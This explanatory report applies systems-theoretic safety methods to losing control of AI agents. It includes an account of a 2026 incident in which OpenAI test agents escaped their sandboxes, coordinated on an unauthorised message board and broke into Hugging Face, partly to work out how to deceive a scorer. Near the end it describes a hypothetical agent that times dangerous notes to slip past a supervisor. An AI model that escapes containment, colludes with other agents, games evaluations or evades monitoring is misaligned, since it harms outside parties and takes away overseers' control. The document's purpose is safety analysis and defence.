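Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy was to make the boundaries of safe work visible, so that people could learn to work near them. Wider safety margins often help less than engineers expect, because people adapt and use up the extra margin.

Leveson similarly proposes monitoring the assumptions that a system's safety depends on. She adapted this method from a planning method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that an assumption has become weak or false and that somebody must act to prevent an accident. At Shell's plant in Moerdijk, the designers assumed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Leveson suggests that an indicator for changes in the catalyst could have shown that this assumption needed checking.

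STPA can supply the assumptions, since each unsafe control action corresponds to something the designers expect not to happen. For each indicator, the organisation writes down the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it is false. An AI company might begin with these:

| Assumption | How to check it | When | Action if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers examine every change properly | Share of changes reviewed, minutes per review, planted errors caught | Weekly | Hold back changes until reviewers catch up |
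| Tests reveal the model's dangerous abilities | Compare the results with what outside users achieve | After each release | Repeat the tests with better methods before the next release |
| The list covers the severe risks | Look for incidents that fit no entry | Monthly | Add an entry or publish the reason for not adding one |
| New safety evidence justifies looser thresholds | Compare the evidence with the new model's test results | Before each revision | Keep the old threshold |

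Leveson distinguishes indicators from the measures that protect an assumption. A shaping action helps keep the assumption true, such as software that blocks unreviewed changes from being installed. A hedging action prepares for the assumption becoming false, such as a quick way to undo a harmful change. A signpost is a foreseeable event that should prompt a new analysis. For the company with ten reviewers, the introduction of AI coding agents would have been an obvious signpost.

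She chooses which assumptions to monitor by whether they could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, not by how likely they are to fail, because estimates of likelihood can be badly wrong. Boeing assumed that a type of battery failure on its 787 would happen once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000, about 385 times the expected rate.

A complicated system depends on many assumptions, but two examples suggest that monitoring them is practical. An early version of Leveson's approach identified 250 risks in a part of NASA's safety organisation, most of which did not need continual checking. The shuttle programme was already collecting 600 measurements a month, none of which helped to predict the loss of Columbia. At a drinking-water plant, researchers used an extension of STPA to find 43 warning signs, of which 37 were new to the plant, and the managers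 added 14 to their safety system. Neither example shows that the method prevents accidents.

The method also cannot monitor an assumption that nobody has noticed, and the pressures that weaken other controls can weaken the indicators too. An audit two years before the Bhopal accident found most of the practices that led directly to it, but the company did not make sure that anyone corrected them. Leveson therefore recommends that organisations agree on the response before an indicator gives a warning, and consider making someone other than the project's managers responsible for acting on the warning.

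## What have systems-theoretic analyses of AI found?

Few researchers have applied systems-theoretic analysis to AI. The Singapore Consensus of 2026 describes such assessments as rare in practice, and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) found only a handful of examples. Most of the hazards identified so far come from how organisations build, check and supervise AI, so testing the model alone would miss them.

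Rismani and colleagues analysed three systems with STPA:

- A Dutch hospital was developing a statistical model to warn doctors of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies before the doctors suspected it.
- Researchers in Canada were developing a program that learns how much insulin an artificial pancreas should give each patient.
- Artists were using text-to-image generators to draw storyboards for videos.

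The lead author carried out the analyses with help from people who knew the systems. For the image generators, that help came from eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

### Hazards that begin during development

At the hospital, one hazard was that the training data might reflect the doctors' own suspicions. If doctors order a certain blood test only when they are already worried about a baby, a model trained on their records could learn that the test itself is a sign of sepsis. The model would look accurate when tested on those records, but in use it would warn doctors only after they had already become suspicious.

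The insulin program's developers might reward it for lowering blood sugar quickly, even when that harms the patient's long-term health. They might also train it in simulations that leave out some groups of patients.

For the image generators, a responsible AI team decided what the training data should exclude, and a product team built the filters. If the responsible AI team had too many reviews, its requirements could arrive late, and the product team might go ahead with outdated filters. Rismani and colleagues found 22 unsafe control actions in this stage alone. Testers could discover that the finished model produces harmful images, but not that an overloaded team was the cause, so the next model might have the same fault.

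Some of the findings were component failures that an FMEA could also have identified. For the artificial pancreas in daily use, the analysts identified 17 unsafe control actions and seven loss scenarios. The scenarios included a broken glucose monitor and damaged pumps, valves or tubes.

### Adapting STPA to machine learning

Rismani and colleagues kept the four steps of STPA but counted a wider range of losses, including the loss of patients' privacy and artists' creativity. They also drew the system's boundaries around the work of developing and using a model, because developers control the data and the design but have much less control over what the model learns.

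Systems-theoretic analyses of AI have had to allow for changes in who controls whom. A sepsis alarm from an AI model is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but a command if the hospital requires them to act on it. In the second case, the model sits above the doctors in the control structure, and a false alarm is more dangerous even though the model is just as accurate.

The analysts also added a type of loss scenario for systems whose abilities change. Developers may retrain a model, or people may find new uses for it, faster than anyone updates the safeguards. Engineers have usually applied STPA to systems with fixed abilities.

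STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, which fits poorly when people make decisions together or influence one another informally. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' values and assumptions, and recommend that several analysts compare their lists.

### Causes of lost control

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contains a table of prompts for analysts in the last steps of STPA. The table covers a simple control loop in which people supervise a system that contains an AI model. Each of its 20 or so rows starts from a broken safety constraint and works back to the command involved, the cause, and the AI characteristic behind it. The table can also be read from cause to effect, which may suit regulators who want to know what a particular characteristic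 could lead to.

To try out the table, they imagined an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified. Human overseers check samples of the chats, compare the flags with other intelligence, and update the agent. The main causes, with an example of each from this case, are:

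| Part of the loop | How people could lose control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers' decision rules | Safety constraints are missing, outdated or relaxed too soon, or people depend on the AI too much to restrict it | The overseers keep relying on the agent despite its errors |
| Overseers' process model | They misjudge the AI's goals or abilities, or miss a change in conditions | Suspects adopt new code words, and the overseers do not realise that the agent misses them |
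| Commands and feedback | Either one is late, missing or wrong | Testing and approval delay an update |
| The supervised system | The AI gives its goals different priorities from those its designers intended | An agent trained to value privacy does not flag chats that would identify people |

A test with realistic chats could reveal the privacy problem, but not how long the agency takes to approve an update or which code words suspects will use next year.

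In another scenario, the agent discovers patterns that predict bomb plots better than the overseers' chosen terms, so it stops flagging some chats that contain those terms. The overseers notice, assume that the agent is faulty and make it go back to flagging chats by those terms. Detection gets worse because the overseers' process model was wrong.

The overseers' feedback could also be too weak. Suppose the agent leaves 100,000 chats unflagged in a week, two of which contain real plots, and the overseers check 500 at random. They have only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing either plot, so in most weeks the sample would show no missed plots.

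The table is more useful for prompting questions than answering them. Every row has the same hazard, "System safety constraint X not met", and the analyst has to supply X. One row gives "human error" as the underlying characteristic, which is as vague as "software defect" was in the FMEA of the car. Barrett and colleagues call the table preliminary and did not compare it with other methods. They also left out managers, regulators and interactions between AI agents, although STAMP analysts often find the reasons for an accident among managers and regulators. They leave open whether the approach would work for far more capable systems.

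### Duties without an owner

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI developer might lose control of a coding agent that its own engineers use. They define loss of control as a situation where people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They modelled a generic company, based mainly on documents from leading developers and on current law, and analysed it with STPA and two other methods.

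Engineers can use Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) before a system has a detailed design. They start from a concept of operations, a document that describes who should control what. They then check whether every control loop is complete, whether somebody is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate with one another.

AI developers do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and similar sources. Their model had 15 controllers: six human roles, five AI systems that monitor or review the agent's work, and four technical controls such as restricted computing environments. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Where the sources described a control in detail, the questions were mostly about quantity, such as whether reviewers could keep up with the number of changes. The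 sources said much less about who was responsible:

- Four duties had no named owner: maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risks, pausing or restricting the model, and reporting incidents to the regulator.
- Four technical controls enforced rules that nobody was named as responsible for writing and updating.
- A senior safety officer could approve temporary use of a model before a full audit, but the sources named nobody with a matching power to withdraw it.

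The last gap may be narrower than it sounds, because in the model's table the same officer makes decisions that can restrict the scope of deployment. However, no named person can pause or redirect an AI model already in use.

No capability test could have found these gaps, since they concern the company's organisation. But an auditor with a good checklist might have found many of them without STECA. Carlucci and colleagues also note that the company may have assigned a duty to someone without disclosing it. Their sources included version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which has since changed, so newer documents may fill some of the gaps. However, the generic company may look better organised than any real one, because it combines controls from several developers.

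### A stop command that comes too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues named six losses:

- L1: Intellectual property or confidential information.
- L2: The integrity of the company's ethical standards or safety policies.
- L3: The company's reputation.
- L4: Revenue or shareholder value.
- L5: Compliance with the law.
- L6: Human control over the company's infrastructure or code.

These are all losses to the company. The analysts treated deaths and the loss of human control over critical infrastructure as losses to society, which they considered a separate, higher-level stakeholder. This kept the analysis manageable, but starting from society's losses might lead to a different list of hazards.

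They then identified eight hazards. The right-hand column, which is not part of their analysis, considers what a test of the model alone could contribute:

| Hazard | What a model test could show |
|---|---|
| H1: The AI has more permissions than its task requires | Nothing about its permissions |
| H2: The company uses the AI's work without an effective independent check | How often the work contains errors, but not whether anyone checks it |
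| H3: Only automated systems filter important monitoring data before a person sees it | Nothing about who sees the data |
| H4: The safeguards do not match the model's abilities or independence | The model's abilities, but not the company's safeguards |
| H5: The AI receives a task beyond those for which the company has validated it | Which tasks it can do, but not which ones staff will give it |
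| H6: The AI works faster than people can detect a problem and intervene | The AI's speed, but not the people's |
| H7: The AI influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it | Little, because the test itself may be affected |
| H8: Other systems depend on the AI so much that the company cannot safely shut it down or undo its work | Nothing about these dependencies |

For H4, H5 and H6, the company needs to test models as well as analyse the organisation, because it cannot match its safeguards to a model's abilities without measuring those abilities.

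The control structure had three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent, which changes the company's code. The analysts found 22 unsafe control actions. In one, the safety team orders the agent to stop only after the agent has produced something harmful. This could happen because a warning waited in a queue, or because the team recognised the danger but needed approval to act.

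Suppose an agent makes a harmful change ten minutes into a two-hour session. The monitoring system examines the session after it ends, and a person sees the alert 30 minutes later, a delay Carlucci and colleagues took from published descriptions. Approval to stop the agent takes another 20 minutes. The stop command therefore comes 160 minutes after the change and 50 minutes after the agent has finished.

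Nothing has failed in this example. The monitor detected the problem, the reviewer understood it, and the stop command works. Faster approval would not help, because even an instant decision would come half an hour after the session. The constraints that Carlucci and colleagues propose would require the company to slow the agent down, or to hold back its work until its overseers can catch up.

### Controls that weaken together

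Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel developed to study how ordinary variation in people's work can combine into an accident. The analyst divides the work into activities, called functions, and describes each by up to six aspects: what starts it, what it produces, what must already be true, what resources it uses, what regulates it, and what time limits apply. The analyst then traces how each function's output affects the others, and asks what would happen if several functions varied at once, each within its acceptable range.

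The model of the coding agent had six functions. One of them, setting policies and permissions, affected four others: the engineer's work, the agent's work, the review of changes and the monitoring. Small adjustments to the policies could therefore weaken several controls at once. Managers might grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the number of changes grows. Each decision may be reasonable alone, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the margin of safety, which makes them a form of migration.

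The chemical plant had three independent checks that each caught 90 per cent of errors, so one error in 1,000 got past all three. If each check's rate falls to 80 per cent, 8 errors in 1,000 get past (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000). If the checks also come to miss exactly the same errors, 200 in 1,000 get past. A manager who looked at each check separately would see only the fall from 90 to 80 per cent.

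FRAM produced three other patterns:

- A company upgrades its model overnight, but the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one.
- The agent writes more and more of the tests and documentation, so its own habits become the standard for judging its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation of a change before or alongside the code, and look for confirmation of it instead of judging the code independently.

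Testing the model's abilities would not show whether these patterns occur. Researchers could study the effect of the explanations by giving them to only half of the reviewers and comparing how many errors each group finds, but this would test the reviewers rather than the model.

FRAM was the least suitable of the three methods for this study. It depends on observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how work was supposed to happen. FRAM also assumes that technology behaves consistently, which they could not assume for the AI agent. It does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls.

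### Possible hazards, not confirmed ones

Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data, such as records of incidents or review times, so they did not confirm that any of these hazards exists at a real company. They also did not rank the hazards, so a developer with limited staff would not know which to address first.

A language model wrote about 250 loss scenarios for the STPA, and a separate instance grouped them into 35 general types. The researchers checked the output but acknowledge that this process can influence which scenarios people consider. They describe the results as candidates and warn that other analysts might draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

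Carlucci and colleagues' claim that model tests would miss their findings is largely true by design, since they set out to study the organisation around the model. A harder test would compare STPA with another method that also examines the organisation, such as an ordinary audit. They rejected FMEA and fault trees on theoretical grounds without trying them on this case. Rismani and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA on image generators, and found STPA more structured and better at revealing hazards that arise from how a company organises its work. But they were comparing their own analyses, so the result needs independent confirmation. Barrett and colleagues' study is not that confirmation, because their example was imaginary and Fillingham worked on both their paper and Carlucci's.

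Developers could check many of the candidates with records they may already keep. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring the time from an alert to an intervention, the number of AI-written changes compared with what reviewers can handle, and the number and age of exceptions to the agent's restrictions. They recommend that companies publish only summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of these figures could help an attacker.

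## What do the 2026 testing incidents show about lists and systems?

Carlucci and colleagues could not say whether the hazards they identified exist at a real company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and investigators later described how people lost control of the agents.

### A test that reached another company

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it runs such tests before releasing a model to learn what safeguards the model will need. For these tests, it switches off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, because they would hide what the model can do.

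In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. The agents could still install software through a shared package service inside OpenAI, and the service had limited internet access.

Most of the attack came from one model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and was using only for internal research. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents gained access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and downloaded private code. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help.

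OpenAI then invited researchers from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

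### How separate agents came to work together

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents rarely gave up and some took greater risks the longer they worked on a task.

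Agents that were stuck explored the package service, one of the few tools they had, and noticed traces of other agents using it. On 8 July, one of them left a request for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over 1,000 messages. They began to divide the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

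The agents had worked out the correct flags within hours, but they had read a published paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. In either case the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. In STAMP's terms, the agents had a wrong process model of the scorer.

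The agents also influenced one another. One agent recognised that it should not damage a system outside the test, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack quickly joined in.

### Who knew what, and when

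OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training continued |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents that were exploring the internal network and using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
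| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and an unauthorised user had administrator-level control of it | Staff took it offline, withdrew credentials and blocked the known flaw |
| 7 July | Repairs were in place | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert led staff to credentials stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the tests and informed Hugging Face |

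According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or why communication between the agents mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had traced it in June. The July repairs erased the board only as a side effect, and the agents soon built another.

OpenAI also had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since used what it knows about the agents' actions to improve its monitoring.

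### The controllers around the test

An analyst using STPA could start with one loss, a break-in at an organisation outside the test, and two hazards:

- H1: Agents under test can reach systems outside the test.
- H2: Agents that should work separately can combine their efforts.

A short version of the control structure has four controllers:

| Controller | Commands | Information it needs | Feedback it got |
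|---|---|---|---|
| Incident leaders | Order repairs, allow tests to resume | What the agents had been doing outside their tasks | Evidence of a compromised service, but not the significance of the message board |
| On-call responders | Stop a run or let it continue | Whether the agents are still isolated | A network alert and signs of a message board |
| Research teams | Choose the tasks, tools and monitors | Which tasks are possible, what the agents are doing | No alerts from monitors of the agents' reasoning |
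| Package service | Accept or refuse requests | Whether a request is really for software | Requests from many agents, with no separation between them |

The real division of responsibility may have been less clear. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Two unsafe control actions stand out:

- The on-call responders do not stop the run on 27 June, when agents are communicating and exploring the internal network (H1, H2).
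- OpenAI resumes the tests on 7 July, when agents can still communicate and reach the internet through the package service (H1, H2).

The restart shows how a sensible repair can leave a hazard in place. Staff had blocked the flaw they knew about, but agents found others within days. The research model had been in training while the earlier message board existed, and OpenAI later found that its training had rewarded some agents for exploring systems outside their tasks. A safer rule would have kept the tests stopped until someone had examined what the agents were trying to do, as well as how they had done it.

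Under a similar new rule at OpenAI for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied on 27 June, responders would probably have stopped the run, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real.

### Was the danger on the list?

OpenAI's list included the ability, since cyber capability is one of the company's Tracked Categories, and ExploitGym exists to measure it. People had also foreseen part of the route. OpenAI was already studying models' ability to undermine safeguards, and in 2023 Shevlane and colleagues had included escape from a computing environment in their list of dangerous capabilities.

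But the list did not cover everything that led to the loss. A developer uses a capability list mostly to decide what protections a model needs before people can use it. This loss happened while OpenAI was still measuring the ability, and it involved a model the company did not intend to release. It also depended on conditions that are not abilities, such as impossible tasks, a shared service, missing monitors and a warning that did not reach the right people.

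### Interactions or poor containment?

The case for blaming interactions is that OpenAI had a reason for each decision that contributed to the attack. It turned off the filters to measure the model accurately. It gave agents a long time to work to find out the most they could do, and it provided the package service because the agents needed software. It trained the model to persist and collaborate because these traits are useful in long projects. Together, these decisions helped a test of a listed danger cause the kind of harm the test was supposed to help prevent.

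The original message board is the best evidence for this explanation. Agents built it in May with credentials OpenAI had given them, and they did not need to exploit any flaw. The package service was not designed to stop users from communicating. An engineer looking for a failure in the service would have checked whether it delivered packages, which it did.

The other explanation is that the list's warning was right and ordinary containment failed. OpenAI knew it was testing a dangerous ability with safeguards turned off. The barrier between the agents and the internet depended heavily on one shared service, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in it.

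FMEA is good at finding weaknesses of this kind. An engineer could have written a row for "agents take control of the package service", with "agents reach the internet" as the effect, without knowing what the flaws were. OpenAI concludes that basic security principles, such as limiting access and separating networks, are as important as ever, and that nobody should assume any single control is fully reliable.

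California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, largely agrees with this explanation. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. But Bonta also blames a company culture that put growth and speed before safety, which is closer to a systems explanation. Because he is suing OpenAI, he has a reason to present the attack as predictable.

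Poor containment explains how the agents reached the internet, but not why hundreds of them attacked the same company or why OpenAI took until 20 July to make the connection. To answer those questions, an investigator has to look at how the agents influenced one another and how information moved through OpenAI.

The incident shows that developers should treat testing a listed ability as a dangerous activity in itself, not that they should abandon capability lists. OpenAI has moved in this direction and now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. This rule combines the two approaches because it bases the level of supervision for a test on the model's capability.

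### The advantage of hindsight

The control structure for this case cannot show that STPA would have predicted the attack, because anyone who draws it now knows that the package service and the decisions of 27 June and 7 July were important. Before the attack, those decisions would have been among many possible unsafe control actions. The FMEA row about the package service is just as easy to write in hindsight.

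Earlier analyses of AI systems suggest that STPA might have found some of the problems and missed others. Carlucci and colleagues identified a stop command that comes too late, which resembles OpenAI's response. But their control structure contained only one AI agent, and Barrett and colleagues left interactions between agents out of their table. An analyst who followed either example closely could have missed the message board.

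### What outsiders can check

The independent evidence is stronger on the agents' behaviour than on the company's. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. These were too many for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Under their agreement with OpenAI, they did not assess the earlier incidents in training, the safeguards or the company's response. The account of who knew what, which an analyst using STAMP would consider essential, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

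The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to go further and examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October, two of whom had helped investigate the attack. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information. They deny this and say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. They also warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues. Whichever account is correct, OpenAI will lose feedback it needs if staff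 become afraid to report problems.

California's lawsuit may produce more evidence. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified.

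With detailed records of those 80 cases, researchers could run a blind trial of FMEA and STPA, which would be a fairer comparison than judging both methods on one famous attack.

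## Does systems-theoretic analysis escape the problem of generality?

STPA also produces lists, and they are complete only for the control structure the analyst has drawn. Few analysts would have included the message board that OpenAI's agents built. If generally capable systems keep finding or creating such channels, STPA has much the same problem as a capability list, because people have to write both before they know everything the system can do.

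### A channel missing from the drawing

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to plan repairs. The agent reads fault reports and writes work orders, which specify where technicians should go and when. It cannot operate any equipment. Six hand-turned valves control how river water and treated water reach the town's mains, and technicians should turn them only on instructions from the control room.

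The loss is that people fall ill from their tap water, and the hazard is that untreated water can enter the mains. In the analyst's diagram, the technicians receive repair orders from the agent and valve instructions from the control room. The analyst checks the repair orders for all four types of unsafe control action. For example, the agent might order a pump repair too late or while the pump is supplying a hospital.

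Work orders also have a box for notes. Suppose the agent writes, "Close valve 4 and open valve 2 before you start." It took this advice from an old manual, written before the company rerouted the pipes. The technicians assume that the control room has agreed and follow the note, and river water flows into the mains. The agent has given a valve command, although the drawing has no arrow for valve commands from the agent.

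An older scheduling program that could only fill in a date, a place and a crew could not have caused this accident. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that AI that can use language becomes more deeply involved with the people around it than its designers realise, which extends the system's boundary. They say many accidents happen because engineers drew that boundary too narrowly and overlooked the people and organisations around the machine. Bloomfield and Rushby fear that with fairly general AI, nobody will know where the boundary is.

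STPA does prompt analysts to ask how technicians receive information, and a defender could reply that a careful analyst would find the notes this way. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Jatho and colleagues in which STPA revealed previously unrecognised hazards in two AI systems, one that monitored drug prescriptions and one that recognised faces for the criminal justice system. But the drawing would still be incomplete with the notes added, because the agent might also put an instruction in an email, a calendar entry or a file that another agent reads.

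The analyst could start from the valves instead. A rule that technicians must phone the control room before turning a valve would cover instructions from channels missing from the analyst's diagram, just as the wholesalers' reserve covered any rush of orders. However, the agent could also contaminate the water by ordering the wrong disinfectant or postponing the cleaning of a filter. As the company gives the agent more tasks, the analyst has to find more routes to the loss.

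### Ashby's law

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In 1956 he published the law of requisite variety, which limits what a controller with few options can achieve.

Ashby described regulation as a game. A disturbance moves first, a regulator sees the move and responds, and a table gives the outcome for each pair of moves. Each side's variety is the number of different moves it can make. The law's simplest form assumes that if the regulator always made the same move, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome.

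Each of the water company's six valves can be open or closed, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible settings. Suppose the agent's notes could lead technicians to any of them. The control room sees the setting and responds by opening or closing three valves of its own, so it has 2³ = 8 possible responses. Suppose also that, for any given response, each of the 64 settings produces a different pattern of flow.

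A particular pattern can then occur only once for each response, so at most 8 of the 64 settings can end in that pattern. The control room therefore cannot reduce the number of patterns below 64 / 8 = 8, however well it responds:

| Responses available | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 8 | 8 |
| 64 | 1 |

These figures are minimums, and a control room with badly placed valves would leave more patterns. Even 64 responses would not guarantee safety, because the table might contain no safe pattern for some settings. But eight remaining patterns would do no harm if all eight kept river water out of the mains.

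So when an AI system has more options than its overseers, they cannot limit the result to a single outcome just by responding to each of its actions. Whether this is dangerous depends on which outcomes remain possible. The overseers may also have fewer options than they appear to. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do, and applies Ashby's law to what it will do. If staff are unwilling to use six of the control room's eight responses because they would cut off the town's water, only two responses count, and at least 32 patterns remain. Responses that come too late don't count either.

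*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law to argue against relying on a single audit to oversee a group of AI agents, since the auditors act once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The paper calls this an application of the law, not a proof. Most uses of the law on AI need the same caution, because nobody has counted a general system's options or checked that they lead to different outcomes. For example, an agent could write "close valve 4" in fifty languages, and all fifty commands would have the same effect.

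### Reducing the options

Overseers do not need a response to every option if they can remove some of the options. Ashby contrasted a fencer, who must watch the opponent and parry each attack, with a tortoise, whose shell reduces many kinds of blow to a slight disturbance without the tortoise having to react. A supervisor who reads every note is like the fencer, and a lock on a valve is like the shell.

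If the company locks three of the six valves, the agent's notes can produce only 2³ = 8 settings. The control room still has 8 responses, and 8 / 8 = 1, so it may now be able to maintain one safe pattern.

Making actions reversible instead removes the condition that every disturbance leads to a different outcome. Suppose staff hold the water in a tank and test it before releasing it. They drain a contaminated tank whichever valve setting caused the contamination, so many settings now lead to the same outcome. If eight settings lead to each outcome for any given response, the minimum falls to 64 / (8 × 8) = 1. The company has not locked any valves, but it has to pay for the tank and wait for the tests.

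Organisations already depend on this kind of reduction. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, draws on the management theorist Stafford Beer, who described how layers of management reduce the variety that reaches the people above. Beer also wanted severe alarms to have a channel that bypasses those layers and reaches somebody with authority to act. Barrett and colleagues point out that a chief executive can control an organisation of thousands, even though it is more intelligent as a whole than any one person. They caution that AI may differ in its speed, how strongly it optimises for its goals and how widely it can deceive.

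Restrictions work only if they apply to the outcome. The company had already denied the agent access to the valves, but technicians could still turn the valves when the agent told them to. Draining a tank prevents harm only if it is done before anybody drinks the water. And the company bought a general agent because it could do many things, so each restriction removes some of its value.

Ashby also wrote about regularities that make disturbances less varied than they seem. If the agent's notes have mentioned only valve 4 for a year, the control room might prepare for that valve alone. But that pattern could disappear when the developer updates the model, whereas a lock would still hold.

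### An agent that chooses its moment

Most causes in an STPA, such as late feedback, broken sensors and mistaken beliefs, do not adapt to the safeguards, but an AI system with goals of its own might. Suppose a supervisor reads the agent's notes before technicians act on them, but only from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on weekdays, which is 40 of the week's 168 hours. If the agent wrote ten dangerous notes at random times, the supervisor would have about a 93 per cent chance of catching at least one. An agent that knew the timetable and wanted to avoid the supervisor could write all ten at night.

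STPA can include an AI system whose goals may conflict with people's. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers should treat such a system as a hazard and set requirements to reduce the danger. Barrett and colleagues, in their table of prompts, treat deception as a reason a process model may be wrong. An AI system might behave well during tests, hide an ability, alter the feedback that people receive, or reject a genuine command by claiming that the sender was an impostor.

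The amount of protection a safeguard gives does change. The supervisor could check notes at random times, which would restore the original odds if the agent could not predict the checks. The company could also use feedback that the agent cannot influence, such as a water-quality sensor that is on a separate circuit and closes the mains automatically. But the analyst has to find these weaknesses before the agent does, and a very capable agent might find more of them.

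### Where the drawing stops

Carlucci and colleagues set the boundary of their analysis at the AI developer's organisation. They could examine the developer's reviewers and monitors in some detail, but a company such as Hugging Face would fall outside the boundary. A boundary around the water company would similarly leave out the developer that updates the agent, as well as other water companies whose agents might make the same mistake on the same day.

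Including everyone would not solve the problem. Carlucci and colleagues kept their drawing simple because a full model of even one developer would have been too dense for their purpose. They argue that these methods at least let others inspect the analysts' judgements, but this helps only if outsiders can see the drawing. An outside reviewer could then ask about the missing developer, even without having thought of the notes.

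### No probabilities and no signal to stop

An STPA of the water company would produce a rule that technicians must not turn a valve without approval. It would not estimate how often technicians might break the rule, or determine how capable a model must be before the company should stop using it. This is a serious gap for anyone who has to approve a release. Bloomfield and Rushby define assurance as justifying a claim that harmful behaviour will be rare, such as no more than once in a million uses.

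Other methods cannot yet produce that number for loss of control either, and an invented one would not help the water company. Carlucci and colleagues give three reasons why the probability cannot yet be estimated: analysts have no established way to divide the route to loss of control into steps they can quantify, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how models tend to behave are immature.

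Long experience may not provide the number either. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each one occurs | Once in 100 million uses | Once in 100 billion uses |
| Overall rate of serious events | One in a million uses | One in a million uses |
| Share of faults seen after a billion uses | All | About 1 per cent |

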